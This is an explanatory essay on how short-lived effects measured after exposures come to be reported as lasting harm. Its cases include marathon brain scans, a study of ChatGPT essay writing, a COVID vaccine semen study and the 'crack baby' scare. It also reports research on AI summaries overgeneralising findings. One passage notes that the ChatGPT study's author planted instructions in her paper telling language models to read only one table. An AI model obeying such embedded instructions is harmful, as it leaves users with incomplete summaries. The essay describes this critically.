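# How short-lived effects come to be reported as lasting harm

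## What would a study have to measure to show that an effect lasts?

An exposure study tests whether something such as a drug, a vaccine or a marathon does harm. It compares exposed people or animals with unexposed ones, or with themselves before the exposure. Finding out whether the harm lasts is harder, because researchers have to measure repeatedly and allow enough time for recovery. Many early studies measure once, hours or days after the exposure.

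Public accounts can present a difference measured the day after an exposure as permanent damage. Others make the opposite mistake and treat a few good results at follow-up as proof that everyone recovers. A related problem occurs with tests of AI models for dangerous abilities, when commentators report a result for one version of a model, under one test set-up, as a settled fact.

### Words for duration

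A transient effect is a measured change that disappears after the exposure ends, such as dulled hearing after a loud concert that clears by the next afternoon. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Neurotoxicity Risk Assessment* (1998) describes such effects as lasting minutes, hours or days, and links them to the presence of the chemical in the body. A residual effect is still measurable after the immediate effect has worn off, and may or may not fade later. A persistent effect is still present at a long follow-up of stated length. A permanent effect never reverses, which no study can observe, so calling an effect permanent always adds an inference to the data.

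Researchers do not all use "residual" and "sustained" in the same way, so the number of days since last use is more informative than either term. The review *Cognitive Alterations in Addictive Disorders* describes work on cannabis in which "residual" covers anything within 14 days of the last use and "sustained" covers two weeks to years.

Regulators sometimes set a time limit for recovery. Under the EU chemicals law reproduced in REACH Online's *Definitions and general considerations*, a substance irritates the eye if the changes reverse fully within 21 days, and causes serious eye damage if they do not. An eye that heals on day 30 therefore counts as seriously damaged. The criteria in REACH Online's *Classification criteria for substances* also include effects that testers do not expect to reverse, so evidence about mechanism can count. For example, nerve cells in the brain have little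 capacity to regenerate, according to the EPA, so proof that cells have died supports a prediction of lasting loss before there has been time to observe it.

The EPA distinguishes among delayed-onset effects, which appear long after the last contact with an agent, progressive effects, which worsen after the agent is gone, and latent effects, which show only under stress or with age. Certain organophosphate compounds (a family that includes many insecticides) cause nerve damage with a delayed onset, so a test the next morning would miss it. A short-lived effect can still be dangerous. The EPA's example is a worker who operates heavy equipment under the influence of a short-acting solvent.

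### A changed marker and a disability

Many exposure studies measure a biological marker, such as a brain volume or a blood protein, because markers change before disease appears. The International Programme on Chemical Safety cites a definition under which a change is adverse if it impairs an organism's functional capacity or its capacity to cope with additional stress, or makes it more susceptible to other influences. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise asks, in *Neurotoxicity Studies*, whether the change significantly compromises the ability to function. A shift on a scan doesn't meet either test by itself. Researchers also have to show that people with the shift remember less, move worse or fall ill.

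Toxicologists disagree about how much weight to give structural changes. According to the IPCS, some hesitate to call a reversible change in behaviour neurotoxic (poisonous to the nervous system) unless permanent structural change accompanies it, while others reply that structural changes can themselves be transient, slow to develop or hard to find. A marker can overstate harm, but a test of function can also miss it, because the nervous system has reserve capacity and can compensate for an injury. A person may therefore score normally while having less capacity left to absorb another injury.

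### One measurement after exposure

An invented example shows why timing matters so much. Suppose that a drug lowers scores on a memory test, and that the deficit *t* days after a single dose follows the formula

E(t) = P + (E0 − P) exp(−t/T)

Here E0 is the deficit right after the dose, and P is the part that never recovers. Every T days, the recoverable part shrinks to about 37% of what it was. The table gives the deficit in points for three imaginary drugs.

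| Days after the dose | Wears off fast (P = 0, E0 = 10, T = 2) | Leaves 5 points for good (P = 5, E0 = 6.8, T = 2) | Wears off slowly (P = 0, E0 = 6.3, T = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 180 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

A researcher who tests everyone on day 1 finds a deficit of about six points for each drug and cannot tell the drugs apart. A larger sample would only make the six-point estimate more precise. By day 14 the fast-fading drug can be distinguished from the other two, but a five-point deficit on that day is still compatible with full recovery by the following summer. A follow-up can rule out little more than recovery that is quick relative to the length of the follow-up. The formula has three unknowns, so solving for P takes three well-spaced readings even if the measurements are perfect, and real recovery may not follow the formula.

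### Comparing users with non-users

In a cross-sectional study, researchers test exposed and unexposed people at a single point in time. The design is inexpensive and can include people with years of exposure, which no laboratory could arrange. But according to the EPA, it does not show whether the exposure or the disorder came first. *Training and transfer effects of working memory updating training*, a study of men who had used methamphetamine for years, says that the drug may cause the cognitive deficits, the deficits may predispose people to use the drug, or both.

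Frequent use can also make a short-lived effect look lasting. If someone took the fast-fading drug from the table daily, and the deficits simply added up, they would settle at about 15 points below normal just before each new dose, but could recover fully by stopping.

Comparing former users who stopped at different times cannot by itself show that any of them recovered. *Examining Age as Moderating Associations Between Methamphetamine Abstinence and Cognitive Function* made this comparison among people with HIV who had been abstinent for up to two years, and it acknowledges the limits. Each participant took the tests once, so the results show differences between people rather than change within any of them. People whose cognition had held up better may also be more likely to stay off the drug, which would make scores rise with longer abstinence even if nobody recovered. The same concern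 applies to the finding, reviewed in *Cannabis and Cognitive Functioning*, that cannabis users' deficits shrink or vanish with longer abstinence.

### Following the same people

Measuring the same people before the exposure, soon after it and again later lets researchers account for differences that were there from the start and observe how long an effect lasts. The result may still depend on when the tests take place and what they test. *Prehabilitation in Alcohol Dependence as a Treatment Model for Sustainable Outcomes* describes one study in which alcohol withdrawal impaired working memory at 24 to 72 hours but not at 16 to 68 days, and another, in mice, in which learning and long-term memory were still impaired after 12 weeks.

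Repeated testing can also make a lasting deficit look like a recovery. People get better at many cognitive tests with practice, as the EPA warns, so a score may return to its old level even though the deficit remains. The agency recommends enough sessions before the exposure for scores to level off. Testing an unexposed group on the same dates with the same tests also helps, because practice should raise scores in both groups.

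Random assignment would deal with most of the remaining problems, but ethics limits it. Researchers can expose volunteers to a solvent for a few hours because they expect the effects to be short and reversible, so experiments of this kind can rarely be used to study lasting effects. Randomised abstinence gets around part of the problem. Researchers recruit people who already use a drug, randomly assign some to stop for a few weeks and the rest to carry on, check compliance with urine or blood tests, and compare the groups. Any advantage for those who stopped is then an effect of stopping, provided that few people drop out or cheat. The design cannot explain a deficit that remains in both groups, which may be permanent damage, slow recovery, or a difference that was there before the first dose.

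### Ten marathon runners

A 2025 paper in *Nature Metabolism* by Pedro Ramos-Cabrer, Carlos Matute and colleagues is an example of repeated measurement. The researchers studied myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates nerve fibres, because rodent studies had suggested that the body might burn it as fuel when other reserves run out. According to the University of the Basque Country's *The brain resorts to myelin when other brain nutrients are depleted* (2025), they scanned ten runners, eight men and two women, before a marathon and again 48 hours after it. Two were scanned again at two weeks and six at two months.

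Soon after the race, the myelin signal was lower in 12 areas of white matter involved in motor coordination and in sensory and emotional integration. At two weeks it had risen substantially but was still below the pre-race level, and at two months the researchers reported full recovery. If they had stopped after the second scan, they would have reported that running a marathon reduces myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain, and their data would not have ruled out a newspaper's claim that the loss was permanent. The 2023 preprint, announced by CIC biomaGUNE, one of the institutes behind the work, was titled "Widespread drastic reduction of brain myelin content upon prolonged endurance exercise", while the title of the published paper begins with "Reversible".

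The scans measure myelin indirectly, by estimating the myelin water fraction, which is roughly the share of the signal that comes from water trapped between the layers of the sheath. The publisher's release in Scimex's *How our brain changes after a marathon* calls it a proxy. The same measure also falls after concussion. In *Myelin Water Fraction Is Transiently Reduced after a Single Mild Traumatic Brain Injury*, a study of college hockey players, it was down two weeks after the injury and close to its old level by two months. A similar drop and recovery can therefore follow a concussion or a long run, so the drop alone does not show whether the brain was injured or used some fuel.

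No one established what the change does to thinking or movement either, and both releases leave that to further research. The University of the Basque Country still reports the researchers' view that marathons do not harm the brain and that using and replacing myelin is beneficial because it exercises the brain's metabolic machinery. That reassurance goes beyond the evidence. Eduard Guasch, a cardiac electrophysiologist in Barcelona who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *The myelin content of the brain decreases after running a marathon* (2025), called the work preliminary and the clinical impact unknown. He also raised the case of athletes who run several marathons a year and may start the next one before their myelin has recovered. Scans around a single race cannot show what happens to those athletes.

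### Why "no difference" at follow-up is weaker than recovery

With only six runners, a study could miss people who never recover. If one runner in five never regained the lost myelin, a random six would include none of those people about one time in four, and the researchers would see six full recoveries. OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria*, the US workplace safety agency's rules for classifying chemicals, note that even well-designed studies may have too few subjects to detect rare but significant effects. A group mean can also return to normal while one member of the group does not.

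An older study with a similar design gives enough numbers to show how much a null result fails to rule out. *Substantial and reversible brain gray matter reduction but no acute brain lesions* (Freund, Faust and colleagues, 2012) reports on men who ran 4,487 km from southern Italy to the North Cape in 64 days, while a truck carried a scanner behind them. Fifteen runners enrolled, ten completed the scans before and during the race, and seven also returned about eight months after it. In those seven, the average volume of grey matter (the tissue that holds most of the brain's nerve-cell bodies) fell from 670.0 ml to 630.5 ml, a loss of about 6%, and was 671.1 ml at follow-up. The difference between start and follow-up was not statistically significant (P = 0.898).

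Switching scanners could in principle have produced the same pattern, because the runners had their first and last scans on university machines and the ones in between on the truck. Freund and colleagues answer that the machines were identical models, that total volume inside the skull varied by no more than 0.3%, and that grey matter kept shrinking between the two scans on the truck. Their answer is fairly convincing, and recovery is also the natural interpretation of the follow-up, especially since the runners' body weight had returned too.

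A P value of 0.898 means that a gap at least this large would turn up about nine times in ten if there were no true difference. It is not the probability that the brains had recovered. The best estimate is complete recovery, but the study cannot rule out partial recovery. A rough back-calculation from the published P values gives a standard error of about 9 ml for the difference, and so a 95% confidence interval from about 17 ml below the starting volume to 19 ml above it. A remaining loss of 17 ml would be more than two-fifths of what the runners had lost, and more than a decade of ordinary shrinkage at the ageing rate the paper cites, less than 0.2% a year.

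Dropout can make a null result more misleading, because when the people who feel worst stay away, those who remain can look healthier than the full group. In the hockey study, the dip was statistically significant at two weeks but not at 72 hours (P = 0.076). Dropout is a likelier explanation than a concussion that had no effect for three days. The paper reports that only eight of the 11 injured players managed the 72-hour scan, because their symptoms were then at their worst.

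To show recovery, researchers have to decide in advance what size of remaining difference is too small to matter, then recruit enough people for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that margin. In the ultramarathon study, a margin of 1% of grey matter would have required eight-month scans of about 45 of the 67 people who started the race, if the true difference was close to zero.

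## How does a short-lived effect turn into "permanent damage" on the way to the public?

Few people who hear about a study have read it. A press officer turns the paper into a press release, a journalist turns the release into a story, and readers pass on the headline with their own comments. Each person has to shorten the text, and it is easy to leave out when the effect was measured. Several small edits can therefore turn a short-lived effect into a claim of permanent damage, even if nobody makes anything up.

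### Five changes of wording

Sometimes a writer leaves out when the researchers measured an effect. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial in which the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, left out the 26 weeks in its summary and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That error favours the drug, but the same omission in a report of harm makes the harm sound lasting.

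Findings also shift from the past tense to the present. TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* contrasts "People with dysphoria were less sensitive to positive information" with "are less sensitive". The present tense turns a study's result into a claim about people with dysphoria (persistent low mood) in general. ChatGPT made this change when Peters and Chin-Yee had it summarise a coffee trial. The researchers had written that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which turned a null result from one trial into a general reassurance.

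A difference measured during a task can also be reported as "damage" or "rewiring". In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people wrote essays. They found weaker connectivity in those using ChatGPT, meaning that the signals at different electrodes were less closely related statistically. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts*, presents this as evidence that AI use "restructures the brain's underlying cognitive architecture". But connectivity of this kind varies with what a person is doing, so a difference during a task does not show that the brain's structure has changed.

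News reports can present screening results and other markers as diseases. Marshall, Blaylock and colleagues (2021), in *Risk messages relating to fertility and pregnancy*, followed the coverage of a study that screened British children's records for signs of fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, lasting problems caused by alcohol before birth. Up to 17% screened positive, which is not a diagnosis. But seven of the 16 news reports presented the figure as certain at least once, in sentences such as "17% of babies are harmed by mothers' drinking".

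Finally, a difference between groups can be reported as a change within a person. Chow (2025) covered the essay study for TIME in *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*. The headline describes a change over time, but Kosmyna and colleagues mainly compared people who used ChatGPT with people who did not. They had no essays that the ChatGPT group had written unaided before it started using the tool.

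### What press releases leave out

Marshall and colleagues also looked at where such changes happen between the paper and the news report. They searched four months of UK print and online news from 2018 and 2019 and found 171 headlines, based on 56 studies, about risks to fertility or pregnancy. For the most heavily covered study in each month, they compared the paper with the press release, if there was one, and with all the news reports they could find.

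In the alcohol study, estimates ranged from 6% to 17%, depending on how the researchers screened the children and filled in missing data. The press release gave only the highest figure, and only one news report, in The Guardian, included the lower ones. The release also omitted the caveat that nobody had shown the mothers' drinking caused the children's problems, though 10 of the 16 news reports included it.

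A University of Bristol press release distorted the timing in a study of mothers' "locus of control", which is how far people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, control what happens to them. Children did worse at maths and science reasoning if their mothers had attributed more to luck or other people. The researchers measured this attitude during pregnancy but regarded it as a stable trait, and parenting and other factors explained more than half of the link. The press release described the trait as "thinking positively during pregnancy", which made an outlook held for many years sound like a nine-month mood that affected the child years later. It also quoted the researchers about mothers changing their outlook, which made a comparison between women read as advice about what would happen if one woman changed. Almost all the headlines repeated the phrase about thinking positively.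 Thirteen of the 16 reports said that the study had not established causation, but none explained the role of parenting.

A press release about eating nuts in pregnancy similarly overstated the benefits. It announced better cognitive function, attention and working memory in the children, but only one measure of attention remained statistically significant after the researchers fully adjusted for other differences between the mothers. None of the 17 news reports mentioned this.

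In the alcohol and locus-of-control stories, most journalists restored the caveat that applies to any observational study, but almost none restored the caveats that required reading the paper. Journalists usually have to open the paper to learn when the researchers took their measurements, so if a press release omits the timing, the news coverage probably will too. Journalists were most careful in covering a study of caesarean birth that had no press release, where they relied heavily on comments from outside experts. That is only one case, and we can't tell how often press releases exaggerate from four stories chosen for their heavy coverage.

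### General claims in the present tense

The loss of detail often begins in scientists' own summaries. Linguists call a statement "generic" when it describes a whole category without giving a quantity, as in "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks". *Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) found generic language in 89% of the research summaries from nearly 1,150 psychology articles, according to UC Santa Cruz (2019). A journalist who writes "ChatGPT weakens memory" is following the same convention.

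Generic claims are hard to refute. Clelland and Haigh (2025) point out in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that people accept them on little evidence and that exceptions do not make them false. One heavy ChatGPT user with an excellent memory would disprove a claim about every user, but not the sentence about ChatGPT and memory.

Scientists may also expect readers to infer limits that they don't infer. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Psychologists rated generics about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical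 researchers rated them about 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them about 0.25 and 0.5 points higher than laypeople did.

Across all the groups, putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered ratings of how widely it applied by 0.36 points and raised its credibility very slightly. A scientist who writes "reduced" instead of "reduces" therefore seems to lose little trust. These differences are modest, though, and the scale concerned which people a finding applied to, not how long an effect lasted. Readers of "ChatGPT reduces brain connectivity" could plausibly also infer that the reduction lasts, but Peters and colleagues did not test that.

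### Summaries written by AI

Many people now learn what a paper says from a chatbot. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten large language models, which power chatbots, and compared them with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was generic, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of the 100 summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote when asked simply to summarise them. Across different prompts, the gap ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

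For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Medical experts writing for other doctors are probably more careful than a university marketing office, so this is a demanding comparison for the models.

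Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request. For DeepSeek, the number of summaries with such a conclusion rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. Anthropic's Claude models generalised less, and Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between the Claude summaries and the originals. That is weak reassurance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because 40 of its 100 summaries contained generalised conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts did (P = 0.064).

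Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes of wording and did not judge whether the broader claims were true, so some of the overgeneralisations they counted may be harmless. They also finished testing in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of the models. But the same kind of change happened to the ChatGPT essay study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that their results "raise concerns about the long-term educational implications" of relying on language models. An AI-generated summary on a copy of the paper's Hugging Face page turns that concern into a finding, and changes its subject from education to cognition, by describing reduced engagement "with long-term implications for cognitive performance".

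### The ChatGPT essay study

Kosmyna and colleagues recruited 54 people aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston and split them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person attended three sessions and had 20 minutes per essay, on topics from the SAT, a US college admissions test. The researchers recorded brain activity with 32 scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and interviewed the writers afterwards.

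Brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT, who also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, an early critique, argues that the weaker connectivity and the trouble quoting were predictable. People find it harder to quote sentences they did not write, and those who generate an essay with a chatbot spend more time reading and editing and less time typing. These results describe what happened while people used the tool or minutes later, so they cannot show whether any effect lasted.

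Only an optional fourth session offers evidence about how long any effect lasts. Eighteen people came back for it and swapped conditions, about nine per group if they split evenly. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, on a topic they had already written about, and showed weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands. This might be a residual effect of using ChatGPT, but a lack of practice could produce a similar gap, because they were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the unaided group had done so three times. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that familiarity with the topic may have affected the results, and recommend control groups that keep the same tool when they return to a familiar topic. There was no later session, so even a real residual effect could have disappeared by the next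 essay.

The researchers released the paper on 10 June 2025 as a preprint, before peer review. The early critique describes a Twitter thread about the paper that drew about 17 million impressions in a day, and disputes the claim that ChatGPT causes a 47% reduction in brain connectivity. Chow's article in TIME was more careful. He told readers that the paper had not passed peer review and that the sample was small, but the headline still described critical thinking as "eroding". The most extreme of these is *Warning*, an obscure blog post whose full title calls the brain's adaptation "irreversible". Its author writes that the "source code" of a neglected mental skill is "permanently corrupted". Nothing in the experiment supports that, and the post is not evidence of how most people understood the study.

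Academic papers also vary in how cautiously they cite the study. *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper about a writing tool, credits it with "the first neuroimaging evidence of cognitive debt accumulation". *PAUSE* (2026) mentions "lingering effects" but labels the study a preprint. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes the study in two sentences and still notes that only 18 participants remained in the last session, so even a short description has room for the caveat.

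Stanković and colleagues also question the results themselves. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect with 95% power, a stricter standard than the usual 80%. They could not tell how the researchers had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests. A "significant connection" in the paper is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them does not necessarily have weaker connectivity overall. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. The paper's results section and discussion contradict each other about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

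The comparison with search engines also weakens the case for cognitive debt. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who had no tools, so using an outside tool did not by itself impair recall. The critique does not show that ChatGPT is harmless, because a study this small cannot rule out a lasting effect either.

### Did the authors invite the reading?

Kosmyna and Hauptmann objected to much of the coverage in their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025). They answer "No!" when asked whether language models are making people dumber. They also ask journalists to avoid "brain rot", "harm", "damage" and "terrifying findings", and point out that the paper doesn't use such vocabulary. The project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calls the study preliminary and leaves long-term effects on memory and creativity to future work.

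But the paper's subtitle, "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt when Using an AI Assistant for Essay Writing Task", presents a hypothesis as if it were the result. "Debt" implies later harm, and "accumulation" implies that the harm grows. The passage that *Cognitive Debt* quotes from the paper states that cognitive debt "results in long-term costs", including less creativity and more vulnerability to manipulation. To show that the debt grows, the researchers would have had to test the ChatGPT users without the tool several times, starting before they first used it, but they tested them without it only once.

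Kosmyna went further in an interview with TIME, saying that she had released the paper early because she feared that some policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten", and that "developing brains are at the highest risk". She may be right to worry about children, but her youngest participants were 18, so her experiment provides no evidence about them. Her own institution, MIT Media Lab, also generalised in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, which gives the core finding as "overreliance on AI may reduce functional brain connectivity and memory recall". Kosmyna and colleagues assigned people to use ChatGPT for a short task and did not measure overreliance.

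So the authors bear some responsibility for the belief that the study found long-term costs. Other people added "brain damage" and "irreversible". Kosmyna and Hauptmann seem to make a similar distinction, since their website lists TIME among the outlets that avoided sensational claims, despite its headline about eroding skills.

Kosmyna had also expected people to summarise the paper with chatbots, so she planted instructions in it, such as one telling language models to read only a certain table. These instructions may have exposed careless readers, but they can only have made those readers' summaries less complete. She believed that chatbots had invented the claim that participants used GPT-4o. The paper did mention GPT-4o, as noted in the early critique, and TIME removed the passage and published a correction attributing the error to a typo by the researchers.

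As of September 2026, more than a year after the study's release, *PAUSE* still cites it as a preprint. Kosmyna and Hauptmann had warned that peer review could take up to two years.

### Semen donors after a COVID-19 vaccine

A short-lived effect can be reported as permanent damage even when the paper's title calls it temporary. In *Covid-19 vaccination BNT162b2 temporarily impairs semen concentration and total motile count*, Gat, Kedem and colleagues (2022) compared samples from 37 semen donors in Israel before they received Pfizer's vaccine and during three periods afterward. Between 75 and 125 days after vaccination, sperm concentration was about 15% lower than before vaccination, and the total number of moving sperm was about 22% lower. The researchers reported recovery in samples taken more than 145 days after vaccination.

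As with the marathon runners, a study that ended earlier would have missed the recovery, and one that ended after the first period would have missed the decline too. Both the delay and the recovery are biologically plausible, because sperm take more than two months to develop and the body keeps making new ones.

The study spread mostly on social media. Altmetric's *Overview of attention for article published in Andrology, June 2022* lists 32,831 Twitter accounts and nine news outlets that mentioned it, though the count does not measure how many of their posts kept the word "temporarily". Claims about the vaccine and sperm were already common. Abd, Muter and colleagues (2022) say in *Effects of Covid-19 vaccination on different semen parameters* that they began their study because news outlets and social media carried many claims of harm without scientific evidence.

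Anyone who cites Gat and colleagues as evidence that the vaccine makes men infertile has made two of the changes of wording, dropping the recovery and replacing a marker with a disease. Infertility means failing to conceive, and the researchers counted sperm, not pregnancies. A man with plenty of sperm can lose 15% of them and still be well within the normal range. Short accounts can get the timing right and other facts wrong. Progress Educational Trust's *Pfizer vaccine temporarily affects semen concentration in sperm donors* includes the recovery within 150 days but gives the number of donors as 220. That figure may come from the number of samples, since the 37 donors provided 216.

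Some critics rejected the recovery instead of ignoring it. *New Israeli sperm donor study raises potential concerns*, a newsletter post, argues that the paper's table of averages still showed the falls at the third measurement, and that the researchers had read their results selectively. The objection deserves an answer, because 37 men, like the seven ultramarathon runners, are too few to rule out an incomplete recovery. Gat and colleagues' conclusion that "long-term prognosis remains good" also goes beyond what they could observe in about five months of follow-up.

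Other studies help only if they measured semen at the right time. *Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines on Sperm Quality*, a systematic review, describes a study of 75 fertile men whose semen was mostly within normal ranges one to two months after the second dose, which is too early to contradict a dip at about three months. Karavani, Chill and colleagues (2022) compared semen from before vaccination with semen from 6 to 14 months after it and reported that the vaccine had not affected sperm quality. Their follow-up is long enough to address a lasting decline, but their participants were men at an IVF centre, and their results don't show whether each of the 37 donors recovered.

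## What became of the prediction that "crack babies" were damaged for life?

In the 1980s, American doctors, journalists and politicians predicted that "crack babies", the children of women who had used cocaine while pregnant, would never develop normally. (Crack is a smokable form of cocaine.) Such a prediction takes decades to check, whereas researchers needed only a few months to check whether sperm counts recovered after a vaccine. In the meantime, the prediction can affect how people treat the children. Researchers have since followed hundreds of them into adulthood.

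### Twenty-three women

*Cocaine use in pregnancy*, the study that set off the coverage, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1985. Ira Chasnoff, a researcher at a Chicago hospital, and his colleagues studied 23 women in an addiction programme who used cocaine, some of them along with narcotics. They compared these women with women taking methadone, a substitute for heroin, and women who used no drugs. The figure of 23 is from the paper's abstract; the magazine City Limits reported 28.

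Cocaine had no measurable effect on the length of pregnancy or on the babies' weight, length or head size. When examined with the Brazelton scale, which assesses how newborns respond to people and surroundings, the exposed babies interacted less and their responses were poorly organised. Four women had also gone into labour with a detached placenta immediately after injecting cocaine. Chasnoff and colleagues called their observations "preliminary" and wrote that a full assessment would need more pregnancies and longer follow-up. They had examined newborns, so they had no data on intelligence or schooling.

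### How the prediction grew

In Retro Report's documentary *Crack Babies*, Chasnoff recalls that reporters from all over the country called within days. CBS News told its viewers that his study covered only 23 babies. But City Limits reports that within days CBS had also found a social worker who was treating an exposed 18-month-old and predicted that the girl would grow up to have "an IQ of perhaps 50".

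Some early newspaper stories were more careful. That December the Los Angeles Times, in *Effects of PCP, Cocaine on Unborn*, reported that scientists suspected the abnormalities "may be permanent". It added that the evidence about such children at school age was little more than anecdotal, and that doctors did not know how much of the trouble came from poor nutrition and poor prenatal care. A 1986 newspaper story, reposted by its author on the blog Every Goddamn Day (2022), described the research as "in its infancy".

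By 1989, the most quoted versions of the prediction no longer included the caveats. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in the Washington Post of a "bio-underclass" whose "biological inferiority is stamped at birth", a passage that FAIR's *The Crack Baby Myth* (2009) reprints. He also predicted lives of "permanent inferiority". A statement in Congress, reproduced by the criminal-justice foundation CJPF, quoted him and called the babies "permanently impaired". Nobody had yet tested a large group of exposed children at school age, because most were too young.

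Some of the alarm came from researchers and clinicians. Chasnoff said on television that cocaine was as devastating to a newborn as heroin, and that these children would not be able to cope in an ordinary classroom. He later told Retro Report that he had probably talked too much and that editors had cut his long explanations. Those cuts may account for missing caveats, but his 1985 data could not support the predictions that were broadcast. In *New Research Finds Little Lasting Harm For 'Crack' Children* (Viadero, 1992), Donald Hutchings, who edited a journal in the field, also blamed clinicians, saying they had invited reporters into the nursery and shown them very sick infants as "crack babies". According to Claire Coles, an Emory University researcher who studied exposed infants, many of the trembling babies on television were premature, and any premature baby could have looked the same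 on camera.

### The objections of 1992

In *The Problem of Prenatal Cocaine Exposure*, a 1992 commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Mayes, Granger and colleagues objected to a "rush to judgment about the extent and permanency" of cocaine's effects. They wrote that no peer-reviewed journal had published a study that followed children forward in time and isolated the long-term consequences of cocaine. They also described five problems with the existing research.

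Many samples were small and unrepresentative. In one early group of 66 exposed infants, ten had died of sudden infant death syndrome, or about 150 per 1,000. Two later, larger studies suggested a rate of 8.5 per 1,000. Researchers also had trouble finding out who had used cocaine. In one study, interviews alone would have missed 24% of the users, and a urine test at birth detects only use in the previous one to four days. Tests that detect mainly heavy users can make typical exposure seem more harmful than it is, but counting users as non-users can hide a real effect.

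Even when researchers knew that a woman had used cocaine, they often did not know how much, when, or with what else. In one study, the babies of women who tested positive weighed 407 g less than other babies, but only a quarter of the gap was directly attributable to cocaine. Cigarettes, marijuana, other drugs and poor nutrition accounted for the rest. After birth, many exposed children also faced poverty, violence, lead poisoning and repeated moves between foster homes, any of which could slow their development. The fifth problem could conceal harm, because a general developmental test might miss damage to the specific functions that cocaine was most likely to affect, such as attention and the regulation of arousal.

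Mayes and colleagues also argued that the label could harm children. Teachers and carers would expect less of them, services would look after them instead of challenging them, and prospective foster or adoptive parents would hesitate to take them. Blaming a permanent biological defect would also let society avoid dealing with poverty and bad schools. They asked policymakers to suspend judgement about the children's development but to provide nutrition, health care and early teaching without delay, since these were worthwhile whatever the drug turned out to do.

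The same year, Chasnoff's team published a two-year follow-up. The exposed toddlers had the same average scores on the Bayley scales, a standard test of infant development, as unexposed toddlers of the same social class. But more of the exposed toddlers had low scores. Zuckerman and Frank (1992), in *Crack Kids*, pointed out that this apparent increase might come from dropout. Three exposed children scored low at 12 months and three at 24 months, but the number tested fell from 57 to 29, so the rate of delay rose from about 5% to 10%. Dropout could also have made the results look better than they should have, if the most troubled families left first. Only 27% of the exposed children recruited at birth remained at age two, compared with 62% of the unexposed.

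### What happened as the children grew up

Hallam Hurt, a Philadelphia neonatologist, and her colleagues compared cocaine-exposed and unexposed four-year-olds from low-income families. According to National Geographic's *Baby Brains*, they found no significant differences between the groups, but IQs in both were around 82 or 83, against an average of 100. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have attributed a loss of 17 or 18 points to cocaine. Long follow-up was hard here too. A news report quoted in MetaFilter's *'Crack baby' study ends with unexpected but clear result* (2013), apparently about the same cohort, says the team had kept track of 110 of the original 224 children.

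Other studies did find a difference, though far smaller than the public had been led to expect. Brown University researchers analyzed studies covering more than 800 elementary-age children and found that those exposed to cocaine scored about 3.26 IQ points lower (Associated Press, *Cocaine Exposure Affects Newborns*, 1998).

Deborah Frank, one of the 1992 critics, published a review of the research in JAMA in 2001. City Limits quotes her testimony from the following year that cocaine had small but identifiable effects on certain newborn outcomes, much like those of tobacco. She said the evidence of long-term effects was "less consistent" and extended only to age six. She also called the crack baby "a grotesque media stereotype".

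By 2013, Maureen Black of the University of Maryland and her colleagues had reviewed 27 studies of more than 5,000 people aged 11 to 17 whose mothers had used cocaine in pregnancy. *'Crack baby' scare overblown, teen research says* (Tanner, 2013) reported that some studies linked exposure to behaviour problems, poor attention, anxiety and worse school performance, but that the effects were mostly small and might have had other causes. In some studies, the exposed teenagers scored lower than others but still within normal limits. These findings rule out the catastrophe forecast in the 1980s, but exposure could still have lowered scores by a few points within the normal range.

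Some of the reassurance also went further than the data supported. Viadero's headline read "little lasting harm" in January 1992, when the children in Chasnoff's latest results were no older than five. The New York Times published "The Epidemic That Wasn't" in 2009, and a Columbia Journalism Review article of the same name suggested that "Hasn't, So Far" would have been more accurate.

### A small gap that remained at 21

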